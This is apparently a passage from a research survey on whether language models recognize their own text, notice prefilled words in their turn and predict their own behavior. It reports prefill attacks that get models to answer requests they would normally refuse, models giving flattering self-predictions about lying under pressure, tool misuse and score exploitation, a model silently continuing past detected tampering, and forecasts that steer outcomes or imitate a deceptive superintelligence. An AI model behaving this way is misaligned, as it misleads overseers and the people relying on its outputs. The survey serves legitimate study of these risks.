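A post-trained reader concentrates probability on a few words, so H(R) is small. Other writers often choose words it gave low probability, which makes the divergence large. The sum is then usually positive, and each unexpected word makes the reader's predictions a little less certain. The sum is exactly zero on the reader's own text, so its predictions are more certain there.

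A base model, by contrast, has learned to match web text, so its average surprise on that text is already close to its entropy. The excess of surprise over entropy is near zero on both web text and the model's own samples.

The earlier writer who chose "all" and "that" equally often caused an average surprise of 1.67 nats, which is an average excess of 0.46. With the invented value a = 0.3 and no intercept, the reader's entropy would rise from 1.21 to about 1.35. A writer who always chose "all" would instead lower it to 1.10, which is below where the reader's own samples would leave it. If this account is right, any predictable text makes a model certain, including its own.

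### Is this recognition?

Asvin G. and Lindsey say that post-trained models recognize their own generations and that this recognition is implicit in their output distributions. This is plainly true in a weak sense, since the models' predictions differ according to who wrote the text. But "recognize" suggests something stronger, that the model internally represents "I wrote this" and uses that representation when continuing the text.

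Memorized texts also produce very low entropy, but the Llama model denied writing them in the tests by Asvin G. This is evidence against the stronger reading.

Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever it was unsure of the next token, a much smaller post-trained model supplied a single word. Most of these words came near the beginning. After them, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly toward the level of a post-trained model, even though another model had written those words and the base model had never been trained as an assistant. Yang and colleagues conclude that models already learn these confident ways of continuing in pretraining, and that a few words in an assistant's style are enough to elicit them. If so, a post-trained model's certainty on its own answers might reflect only a familiar way of continuing, rather than recognition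 of its own text.

Familiarity with a style can't be the whole explanation, because a passage the model had written for one prompt made it less certain when pasted into the answer to another. Role and persona also matter, which a simple measure of how common a text is would not predict. The model's internal representations of surprise and entropy change too. When the post-trained model reads web text, they lie along nearly the same directions in its activations as in the base model, with one exception among the eight quantities tested, but they lie along different directions when it writes as the Assistant. The model may therefore enter a distinct state when it is writing. However, the comparison is between chat answers and web text, so the change may be due as much to the format as to the author.

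A model's certainty about its predictions might help it recognize its own text, and models can be trained to report that certainty. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their own processing, including the entropy of their prediction at a given token, and they learned to do so without losing other abilities. As with the classifier of Ardoin and colleagues, connecting the signal to an answer took extra training. Geiping starts from the premise that models do not observe such internal states in ordinary training.

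The gap also can't come from a memory of having written the words. In the comparison between the five models, a program fed the finished answers back in, and the network would compute the same activations for the same words in the same context even if another copy of the model had written them. "Its own text" here means text that the model would be likely to write at that point. A system that reads its own output in the same form as all other text may only be able to recognize it in this sense, and the Assistant's explicit judgments seemed to track something close to this likelihood.

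An experimenter could separate the two readings by comparing the model's own text with another writer's text that is equally surprising to the model, token by token. If the model were still more certain on its own text, surprise alone could not explain the effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace only part of the effect to surprise, so that result is possible. They suspect that models combine several cues, including their style, the dispositions of their default character and their plans for the answer, but they have not established how a model recognizes its own text or how the record of surprise changes the entropy.

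Some of the experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the comparisons between models involved systems well behind the best available. None of the experiments tested agents, whose context alternates between their own words and large amounts of text from files, searches and other programs. The institute's review would also run to thousands of words about a world the model has never seen described, while the 20 questions had familiar answers that assistants give many times a day.

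## Do models notice words in their turn that they did not write?

In the health institute's finished document, the model's review would follow a foreword written by the staff. A model that notices where its own text begins could avoid treating its own guesses as evidence, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. But it would also recognize that someone else supplied the foreword, possibly to mislead it.

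Experimenters test this with prefills, words that someone else puts into the model's turn. The chat template labels these words as the Assistant's, so the model can't use the label to distinguish them from words it wrote.

### Settling on a topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open and the other set it. In the food pair, for example, the open prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other asked about haggis. They sampled 50 answers to each open prompt at temperature 1 from a post-trained model and from its base model. In all eight domains, which included sports, philosophers and inventions, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer different topics.

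They describe the post-trained model as committing to a topic before its first word, but the counts alone don't establish this. A model that nearly always names pizza may have settled on pizza before it started, or it may just give "pizza" a high probability when it gets to that word.

They then prefilled the response to both prompts with "Haggis is", the first few words of the model's own answer to the haggis prompt. The model would have started this way anyway after the haggis prompt, but it would probably have picked another food after the open prompt. In every domain, the post-trained model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a question that was still open.

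The style of the inserted words can't explain the difference, because the words were the same in both cases and the model had written them itself. But "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin an answer to "Think of a food", whatever food the model had in mind. The link between surprise and entropy could therefore produce the increase even if the model had no plan. A prefill that named the model's favorite food just as abruptly would help separate the two explanations.

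### Swapping the stored prompt

In the next experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They asked it to answer the question, examine its answer for signs that they had done so, and end with an explicit verdict.

To find out what the verdict depends on, the researchers altered the model's stored version of the prompt. As a model like Llama reads a token, each layer computes numbers called keys and values, which later tokens use through a mechanism called attention. The model caches these numbers to avoid recomputing them. Because the two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens, the researchers could replace one prompt's cached numbers with the other's.

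In one version, the model answered the open prompt freely and, without a swap, correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced the stored open prompt with the haggis prompt, the model reported a prefill that did not exist. They could induce this error in all eight domains, though in some the swap had to come at the right moment.

The opposite swap, replacing the stored open prompt with the one that matched the prefill, made the model miss real prefills. The researchers tested this in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After it, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

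Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the prompt's tokens and later compares it with the answer. This may be right, but the cached numbers also contain the request. After the first swap, the model in effect has a question about haggis and an answer about some other food. Any reader who compared the two would suspect something was wrong, even without knowing what the writer intended. To test whether intention matters, one could swap two open prompts that make the same request in different words but lead the model to choose different foods.

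### Why the report and the entropy effect are separate

Either way, the experiment shows that the model's verdict does not depend only on the surprise that affects its entropy. The model registers surprise as it reads each token of the answer, so the activations on the answer, including any trace of surprise, were fixed once the answer was complete. The swap still worked when the researchers made it after that, just as the model began its analysis.

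When the model missed a real prefill, the unexpected opening was still in its answer, and its activations there had not changed. It also reported prefills in answers it had written entirely itself. Surprise at the answer's words is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the model to report a prefill.

The comparison at the end could still have used the same internal representation of surprise. To check, the researchers calculated how the swap changed what attention passed to later tokens. They split this change into the part along the directions they had found for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, and adding only the remainder had the full effect of the swap.

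This is good evidence for two routes, at least in this model and for this task, though surprise that the model encodes along other directions could still play a role. Explicit judgments of authorship may also work differently, as the steering experiment on finished summaries suggested. But the result means that a model could correctly report a prefill without any change in its entropy, or become less certain after a prefill and still report that it wrote every word.

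### Planting a word in earlier activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in the model's answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

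Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefilled word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. As a control, Lindsey used a vector for an unrelated word to check that the match with the prefilled word mattered. Adding the matching vector after the prefill, while the model read the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect.

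The timing matters because a model could judge the word either by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. If it relied only on the written words, adding a vector to its earlier activations should not change its judgment. Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier activations for something like an intention.

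This is stronger evidence than the swapped prompts because the written sentence stayed the same. But the planted vector may also have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. In a related test, the models could copy a sentence correctly while such a vector was present, so the vector does not have to replace the text they read, though it could still change what they associate with that text.

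The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, although many other models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Two other tests, in which the model had to detect or name a planted concept, worked best about two thirds of the way through. Planting the vector at that depth had no effect in the prefill test. So even explicit reports about internal states probably rely on several mechanisms.

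### Prefills that oppose a stable preference

These experiments explain how some models notice a prefill, but not how often models do so. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models with trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee, because a model might reject an outrageous insertion for its content without noticing that someone had inserted it. They wrote 1,527 such questions, asked each in seven different wordings, and kept, for each model, the ones it answered the same way every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had 652.

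The researchers then inserted text that argued for the other option. It was either the start of the model's reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. Once the model had responded, they asked whether all its earlier words were its own, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning. These are the results for Opus 4.5, as shares of all cases in each row:

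| Inserted text | Noticed | Noticed, but followed anyway | Not noticed, but departed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never replied "not me" when nobody had inserted anything, so that reply was a very reliable sign of an insertion. A reply of "me" was weak evidence against one. If half of all conversations contained an insertion, a "me" would lower the probability of an inserted opening from 50% to 39%, and that of an inserted earlier answer from 50% to 48%.

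Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better than Opus 4.5 at detecting text inserted into its turn. It detected 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings, with a few false alarms. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost none of the inserted text.

In these trials, each model had written the inserted text itself, on instructions to argue for a given option, so a low score doesn't mean that the model would miss text it hadn't written. When another model rephrased the text and kept the argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 noticed rose almost fivefold. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions after seeing five of its own normal answers as examples, it noticed only 6% of the inserted reasoning and none of the other insertions. This suggests that it relied heavily on style. Some models needed a much more obvious difference in style, and some missed even that.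 When the insertions were rewritten in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 noticed 93% of them and DeepSeek V3 noticed none.

### How the question changes the answer

With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 noticed 95% of the inserted reasoning. Letting the model reason before it replied helped a great deal, as did describing how prefills work and what signs to look for. Asking only whether the model had written every word, without mentioning prefills, gave worse results than the standard question. The low rates in the table are therefore partly due to how Wang and colleagues asked.

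But the 95% probably overstates how well the model recognizes its own reasoning. Anthropic does not let users insert text into its models' hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible answer, after a marker that normally opens a reasoning block. Of Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, 97% cited something odd about the structure, almost always the marker. For inserted openings, it mostly cited a style unlike its own, or claims to tastes and experiences it does not have.

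Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found similar sensitivity to wording in ten open models. They used prefills that got the models to answer requests they would normally refuse, and on average the models said they had intended 25.3% of these answers. Qwen models often disowned such an answer when asked whether they had meant it, but almost never agreed that someone had tampered with it. When the prefill was harmless, they claimed it about as readily as an answer they had written themselves. They seem to have been judging whether the answer was acceptable rather than who had written it.

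### Noticing a prefill and departing from it

A model can also abandon an inserted answer without reporting that it was inserted. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 normally preferred a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn, but the researchers inserted an earlier answer favoring the lawn. When asked for a final choice, the model switched to the wildflower garden. It treated the inserted answer as its own, explaining that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value.

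Across all models, types of insertion and directions of argument, the correlation between how well a model noticed insertions and how often it departed from them was only 0.08. Rephrasing by another model made the Claude models notice more insertions but had little effect on whether they departed from them. In all eight models, departures depended most on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference.

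Noticing an insertion and departing from it can still be related in individual cases, even though the correlation across models and conditions is weak. For inserted reasoning, the figures in the table imply that Opus 4.5 departed from about two thirds of the insertions it noticed and fewer than two fifths of those it missed. The departure could have prompted the noticing rather than followed from it, because the researchers asked about insertions only after the model had answered. A model that has just contradicted its earlier words has a new reason to suspect them. Opus 4.5 cited such a contradiction in half of its explanations for flagging a complete earlier answer.

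On questions about ethics and AI behavior, where models have firmer views, Opus 4.5 departed from the inserted reasoning 87% of the time, up from 49% on the trivial questions, but its ability to notice the insertion fell almost to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the inserted words its own mistake.

If the institute put the foreword in the model's turn, the review might gradually drift back to what the model would normally write about antibiotics, including the AI tools that the foreword ruled out. This could happen even if the model never identified the foreword as someone else's. However, the experiments concern preferences and moral judgments, and a model may be more likely to go along with an invented history than with an opinion it disagrees with.

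### Success and formatting as clues

Longer records of models' work contain clues that have little to do with authorship, such as whether the work succeeded. Wang and colleagues showed models records of their own and other models' work and asked who had produced each one. Some models attributed successful programming work to themselves more often than failed work, much as some had picked the better of two texts as their own in the authorship quizzes.

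The researchers' software caused a different problem by adding hidden formatting tags to some messages when it reloaded them. People viewing the transcripts could not see the tags, but they were in the models' input, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags changed its answers considerably on one set of conversations.

No model did well on every kind of record. Opus 4.5 was good at recognizing its own programming work but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 was better on the chats. These results are hard to reconcile with a general sense of authorship, and easier to explain if each model uses whatever clues each kind of record provides.

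### When nobody asks

Wang and colleagues ran the test closest to the institute's situation, in which nobody asks about authorship. They took 198 existing conversations, replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source, and asked each of 14 models how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited that turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given a replaced turn and an untouched one, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Several older GPT models did worse than chance.

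The tested model didn't write the original turns in these conversations either. The test therefore measured whether a model notices that one turn doesn't match the others, which any attentive reader could do. The test is still relevant to the institute's document, where the style may change abruptly after the foreword.

The models also had to identify which sentences in a turn came from another source. Opus 4.6 scored poorly, while GPT-4o-mini scored highest even though it could not tell replaced turns from original ones. The scoring favored models that named many sentences, because it covered only altered turns, and a model that listed every sentence in a fully replaced turn would get full marks. Opus 4.6 may have scored low only because it named the most suspicious sentence and stopped. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could find the exact point where a foreword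 ends and its own text begins.

Finally, the researchers asked the models simply to continue the conversations. For every model, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering, and the models carried on about as often after a replaced turn as after an original one. In one case, a turn about a piece of software was inserted into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 had rated this turn as certain to be an insertion, but it continued the conversation without mentioning the insertion.

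Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track this ability in new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are much newer than the models in the study, has a section on self-recognition bias but no separate section on noticing prefills.

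## Can models predict what they themselves would say?

A model that forecasts its own behavior has no text to examine, unlike one that judges authorship or detects a prefill. The health institute's predictor would need to make such forecasts as soon as it assigned some probability to having written the text it was reading. In the earlier formula for that case, small errors in q, the predictor's estimate of what it would write, could greatly change the next paragraph.

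### Having a prediction and knowing about it

In one sense, every language model predicts its own words perfectly, because the program draws each token from the model's own distribution. If a user asks "What would you say if I asked you to complete 'So long and thanks for'?", the model can answer without any knowledge of itself by ignoring the first half of the question and completing the phrase.

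Predicting the second letter of a completion is harder than writing the completion, because the model has to work out a likely completion, keep from writing it, and derive a fact about it. For this reason, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about properties of their answers. They also point out that base models give well-calibrated probabilities for the next token, but that this doesn't imply the models can tell in advance whether they will answer a question correctly.

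Geiping's training included asking the model what probability it had given to the token that followed "cat" earlier in the conversation. The network must have computed that probability, but reporting it later is a separate skill.

### A model and an outside observer

Binder and colleagues collected about 30,000 examples of a model's behavior. Each example described a prompt and asked about one property of the model's answer, such as its second character, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would pick the option that made more money. They found the correct reply by running the model on the prompt separately. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, then fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. They tested both on kinds of prompts that were not in the training, without letting either write out its reasoning first.

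Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. General ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted its own answers better than the other model could predict them. Even with more data, the gap remained, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

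This advantage is the evidence for what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice in yourself without observing your own behavior, while other people have to go by what you say and do. In the experiment, GPT-4o is like those other people. It has seen thousands of Llama's answers, so if Llama still predicts itself better, Llama presumably has information that those answers don't provide.

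The self-trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their second and third choices were, although they were trained only on the most likely one. For "So long and thanks for", a perfectly calibrated model would predict that the second letter of its next word is "l" (from "all") 44% of the time, "h" (from "the" or "that") 41% and "o" (from "your") 15%. On a test with sequences of animals, training reduced Llama's average error in predicting itself from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. Training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3.

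In another test, the researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about the model itself. On new prompts where the model's answer had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

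Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in earlier layers and extract the second letter, "u", in later ones. This would explain why the training failed for longer answers, since a network probably cannot compute an entire movie review before it writes the first word. When models had to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response, they did no better than always guessing the most common reply.

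The advantage also disappeared when Llama had to predict whether it would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, which was also predicting Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time. Both were well above the 50% baseline. Apparently another model can learn to predict when Llama will change its answer as well as Llama can.

Predicting whether the review's fifth paragraph would recommend restricting antibiotics on farms is more like predicting the movie review than predicting the second letter of a word. If models predict their own output by simulating an answer in a single pass, they may predict their next few words well but their conclusions poorly.

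### Is the advantage due to self-knowledge?

Llama might predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does just because the two models tend to answer differently. Suppose each model, when asked which animal Llama would name, tends to give the animal it would name itself. Llama would then be more accurate without having any information specific to itself, and a very similar model might predict Llama's answers just as well.

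Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that takes similarity into account. They used 21 open models, including base models and versions of the same model that developers had trained from different random starting points. For a pair of sentences, S₁ and S₂, they measured a model's actual preference as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

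They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored each answer. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's.

The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The correlation between a single model's answers and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when models chose between two possible next words. Some of the contexts for these choices were nonsense or random words, so there was no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

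This result is compatible with *Looking Inward*, in which Binder and colleagues also saw little self-prediction before training. Song and colleagues did no training, and they acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. But their objection to *Looking Inward* still applies, because that paper did not use a nearly identical model as the outside observer.

Two later studies found a self-prediction advantage without special training, but the same objection applies to both. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models four tasks, including predicting one of the first ten words of their own answer. On average, models predicted their own answers better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the researchers had chosen tasks on which the models gave very different answers, so a model that assumed every other model would answer as it does would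 still have predicted itself better than the others did. Predicting the first word is also nearly the same as just answering the question.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of its behavior helps another model predict that behavior. Self-explanations helped more than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. Access to its own written reasoning may account for part of a model's advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also had an advantage. The outside explanations again came from different model families rather than from closely related models.

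Some researchers think privileged access would not be enough to establish introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model simulating its own answer has privileged access, but argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as states, which a simulation need not do. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. The models they tested could reason about their own sampling temperature, but judged it no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures. Lindsey's experiment with planted words and prefills is more direct evidence that a model can use an internal state, though it concerned a word already in the text.

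These distinctions matter less for forecasting. A predictor that simulates its next answer has a usable q, whether or not this counts as introspection. So does one that relies only on what AI assistants usually say, provided it is a typical assistant. The estimate's accuracy matters, and so does whether it covers more than the next few words.

### Tendencies across many situations

A model that cannot simulate a whole review might still know that it tends to recommend caution. Betley and colleagues (2025) found some knowledge of this kind in models they had fine-tuned. According to Song, Mahowald and Hu, models trained to produce insecure code described their behavior with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds that models trained to make risky decisions could also describe that tendency.

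These models learned the behavior from examples, so the descriptions must have come from somewhere else. Song and colleagues suggest they came from pretraining, where text about unsafe code may already have linked such code with admissions that it is dangerous. A follow-up by Bozoukov and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a single vector in the model's activations can capture the process. The same change during fine-tuning might therefore have produced both the behavior and the description, without the model observing its behavior in order to describe it.

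In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know about their own tendencies when nobody deliberately trained those tendencies into them. They measured 12 models on nine benchmarks covering behavior such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. One benchmark measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each exam subject. The model then had to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between a model's predictions and its behavior would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions were no guide to the behavior.

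| Information provided | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asking the same model about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behavior in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, giving the same record to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asking the same model about AI agents in general |

Giving models more information improved their predictions, but a model's answers about itself never predicted its behavior better than the comparison did. When models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behavior better (0.35) than its own answers did. The other models' average measured behavior predicted it better still (0.53).

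On some benchmarks, there was little about an individual model to know. Differences between models accounted for only about 4% of the reliable variation in how accurately they answered exam questions, because all of them found the same subjects hard. But the share was as high as about 97% on tests of whether agents follow company policies, and the models did not identify their own tendencies there either. (In those tests, they saw only the start of a long interaction, so their failure may partly reflect how hard such interactions are to forecast.)

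Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. On the six benchmarks where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The three largest models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

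### What training teaches

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting its own answers to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general behavior and its actual behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the computation that produces the answer to a single prompt already contains that answer, so training only has to connect it to the reply. They also propose that no single computation represents how often a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so training could teach that rate only as a separate fact. Their hypothesis fits the earlier failures on long answers.

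Models trained directly on such rates got better at predicting them but did not improve broadly on other benchmarks. Training also changed the behavior the models were learning to describe. Llama's behavior changed the most, so its self-description partly described an earlier version of the model. Geiping tries to avoid this problem by recomputing the correct answers from the current model during training. Geiping argues that otherwise the model can only learn to reconstruct the old answers from clues in the text.

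Other work from 2026 trained models to predict how a change to the prompt would affect them. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer to an arithmetic problem would stay the same if a short misleading statement were added, but the statement changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a programming task would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did.

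Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the overall scores of three families of open models, and some of the improvement transferred to kinds of questions not used in training. Zeng and colleagues tested how well the improvement carried over between models and concluded that the improvement was not direct evidence of privileged access. The models may have become better at judging what influences language models in general.

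In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in ordinary use, then edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Models trained on thousands of such experiments became better at predicting how edits would change their own behavior, including in a setting left out of the training.

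Karvonen and colleagues also gave an outside predictor three tools for reading the model's activations. None helped it predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools often revealed both the concept the edit targeted and the behavior in question, but almost never that one caused the other. So even a model that could read its own activations might not learn from them how it would behave if the prompt were different.

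### Forecasts about something else

These experiments use direct questions about the model itself. A predictor whose output people read would have to use its knowledge of what it would say when forecasting something else. Suppose hundreds of hospitals ask the same model which of two antibiotics to stock for the winter, and all follow its advice. To forecast which drug will run short, the model has to work out what it would recommend and then how the resulting orders would affect supplies.

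An experimenter could test this by telling the model in one version that the hospitals consult it, and in another that they consult a different, named model. The two models would need to prefer different drugs. If the model forecast a shortage of the consulted model's preferred drug in each version, it would be using knowledge of itself, at least in the first. The recommendation is a single word, and models have had some success at predicting their own answers of that length.

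The closest existing tests involve copies of a model. Binder and colleagues saw no clear improvement in a model's ability to coordinate with itself after their training. The training also brought no consistent gains on the self-knowledge benchmark of Laine and colleagues, apart from one task that resembled it. Naphade and colleagues had a model write ten clues to a secret word, then asked a fresh copy to guess the word from them. Every model they tested succeeded more than 90% of the time, and good clues would help any reader, so the results are weak evidence about which models understand themselves.

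The calibration results roughly indicate how errors in self-prediction could affect the institute's predictor. In the earlier example, a predictor that overestimates its own chance of writing A by e writes A with probability 0.5 + e σ/(1 − σ), where σ is its confidence that it is reading itself. With Llama's average error after training, 0.087, this probability reaches 1 when σ is 85%. With the average error before training, 0.23, it reaches 1 when σ is 68%. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the errors come from questions about animal names and real errors would not all favor the same token.

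## What happens to a forecast of a world without the model?

Suppose the health institute's model has written three paragraphs of its review and has inferred that it probably wrote them. The foreword still describes a world with earthquakes, ruined chip factories and no advanced AI. This seems to conflict with the model's inference, and the fourth paragraph depends on how the model handles the conflict.

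### Three ways to write the fourth paragraph

The model could keep the hypothesis and treat its own paragraphs as if the review's human author had written them. The fourth paragraph would then describe what doctors would have found in a world without advanced AI, as the institute wanted.

The model could also drop the hypothesis and predict what an AI would write. The institute might notice if, for instance, the review credited a new drug to an AI system. But it might not notice if the review still mentioned the earthquakes while its medical ideas came from the model's prediction of what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous because the predicted AI might be a powerful one that wants to mislead its readers. The model could make such a prediction without being very capable itself or having examples of such an AI in its training data, just as a person can try to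 write what a malicious superintelligence would write.

The model could also treat the whole document as fiction. This is more likely for a review dated 2050, because no genuine document from 2050 exists yet. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its judgments were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and much newer models may behave differently. A story about antibiotics could still contain sound medicine, but it could also describe a drug as effective just because that suits the plot.

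Similarly, the model might recognize the foreword as a prompt and predict how its author would have continued it. The institute would then get more foreword instead of a review. A chat template makes this less likely, because it marks where the user's text ends.

Any of these responses could produce the same fourth paragraph, so the institute could not tell from a single review which one had occurred.

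### Writing the page and being in the world it describes

A model can recognize that it is an advanced AI and that it wrote the page without concluding that the foreword is false, because the model exists in the real world and the foreword describes a different one. Believing that it wrote the text does not commit the model to believing that it exists in the world the text describes or that its output affects that world.

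*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) compares a predictor of hypothetical worlds to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows that they exist and that the fight is fictional, but they may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, a forecast about a world without the forecaster can serve a purpose in the real world.

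A predictor can also exist in the described world without affecting it, for example if it runs on a sealed computer and nobody reads its output. Its output can also affect a world even if the predictor has no beliefs about itself. In an example from Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), people secretly watch a system's predictions of stock prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of falls therefore turn out wrong more often than its predictions of rises, and further training gradually teaches it to stop predicting falls.

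The inference from authorship to existence assumes that the page comes from the described world. In Hubinger and colleagues' camera picture, a predictor treats everything on the page as an observation of a single world. The review is then a real document in the world of 2050, and if the model wrote it, the model must exist there. A model that reads the foreword as "suppose this had happened" avoids the problem, because it can treat the page as a real-world document about a different world.

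Getting from existence to influence takes a further assumption, that somebody in the described world reads the output or that another system anticipates it.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Influence matters because several different forecasts could each come true if the model made them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on past stock prices and news articles that has to forecast a price one year ahead. If investors act on its forecasts, a forecast of a fall can make them sell, which causes the fall. A forecast of a rise could come true in the same way. Most investors would prefer the rise, but once the model has forecast a fall, each of them does better by selling.

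*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction self-fulfilling if it equals what the forecaster believes given that it has made that prediction. The toy company from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how to find one. If the company would earn v without any forecast, it earns 0.7v + 0.6p after a public forecast of p. This is the rule behind the earlier example, in which a forecast of 6 led to earnings of 7.8. For v = 6, a self-fulfilling forecast has to satisfy

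p = 4.2 + 0.6p

and the only solution is p = 10.5.

Other cases have more than one solution. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks a predictor how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. The answer therefore affects whether the startup succeeds. Announcing a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. A forecast of 0.8 would also be correct, though only precariously.

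A predictor that chose among such answers would influence which outcome occurs, even if its only goal were accuracy. It might favor whichever outcome is easiest to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

Nobody can say in advance whether a language model would take the influence of its forecast into account. The training data contain no case in which the model's forecast changed the outcome, so training does not reward the model for considering that influence. They also contain no case in which the forecast should have changed the outcome but did not, so training does not teach the model to ignore it either.

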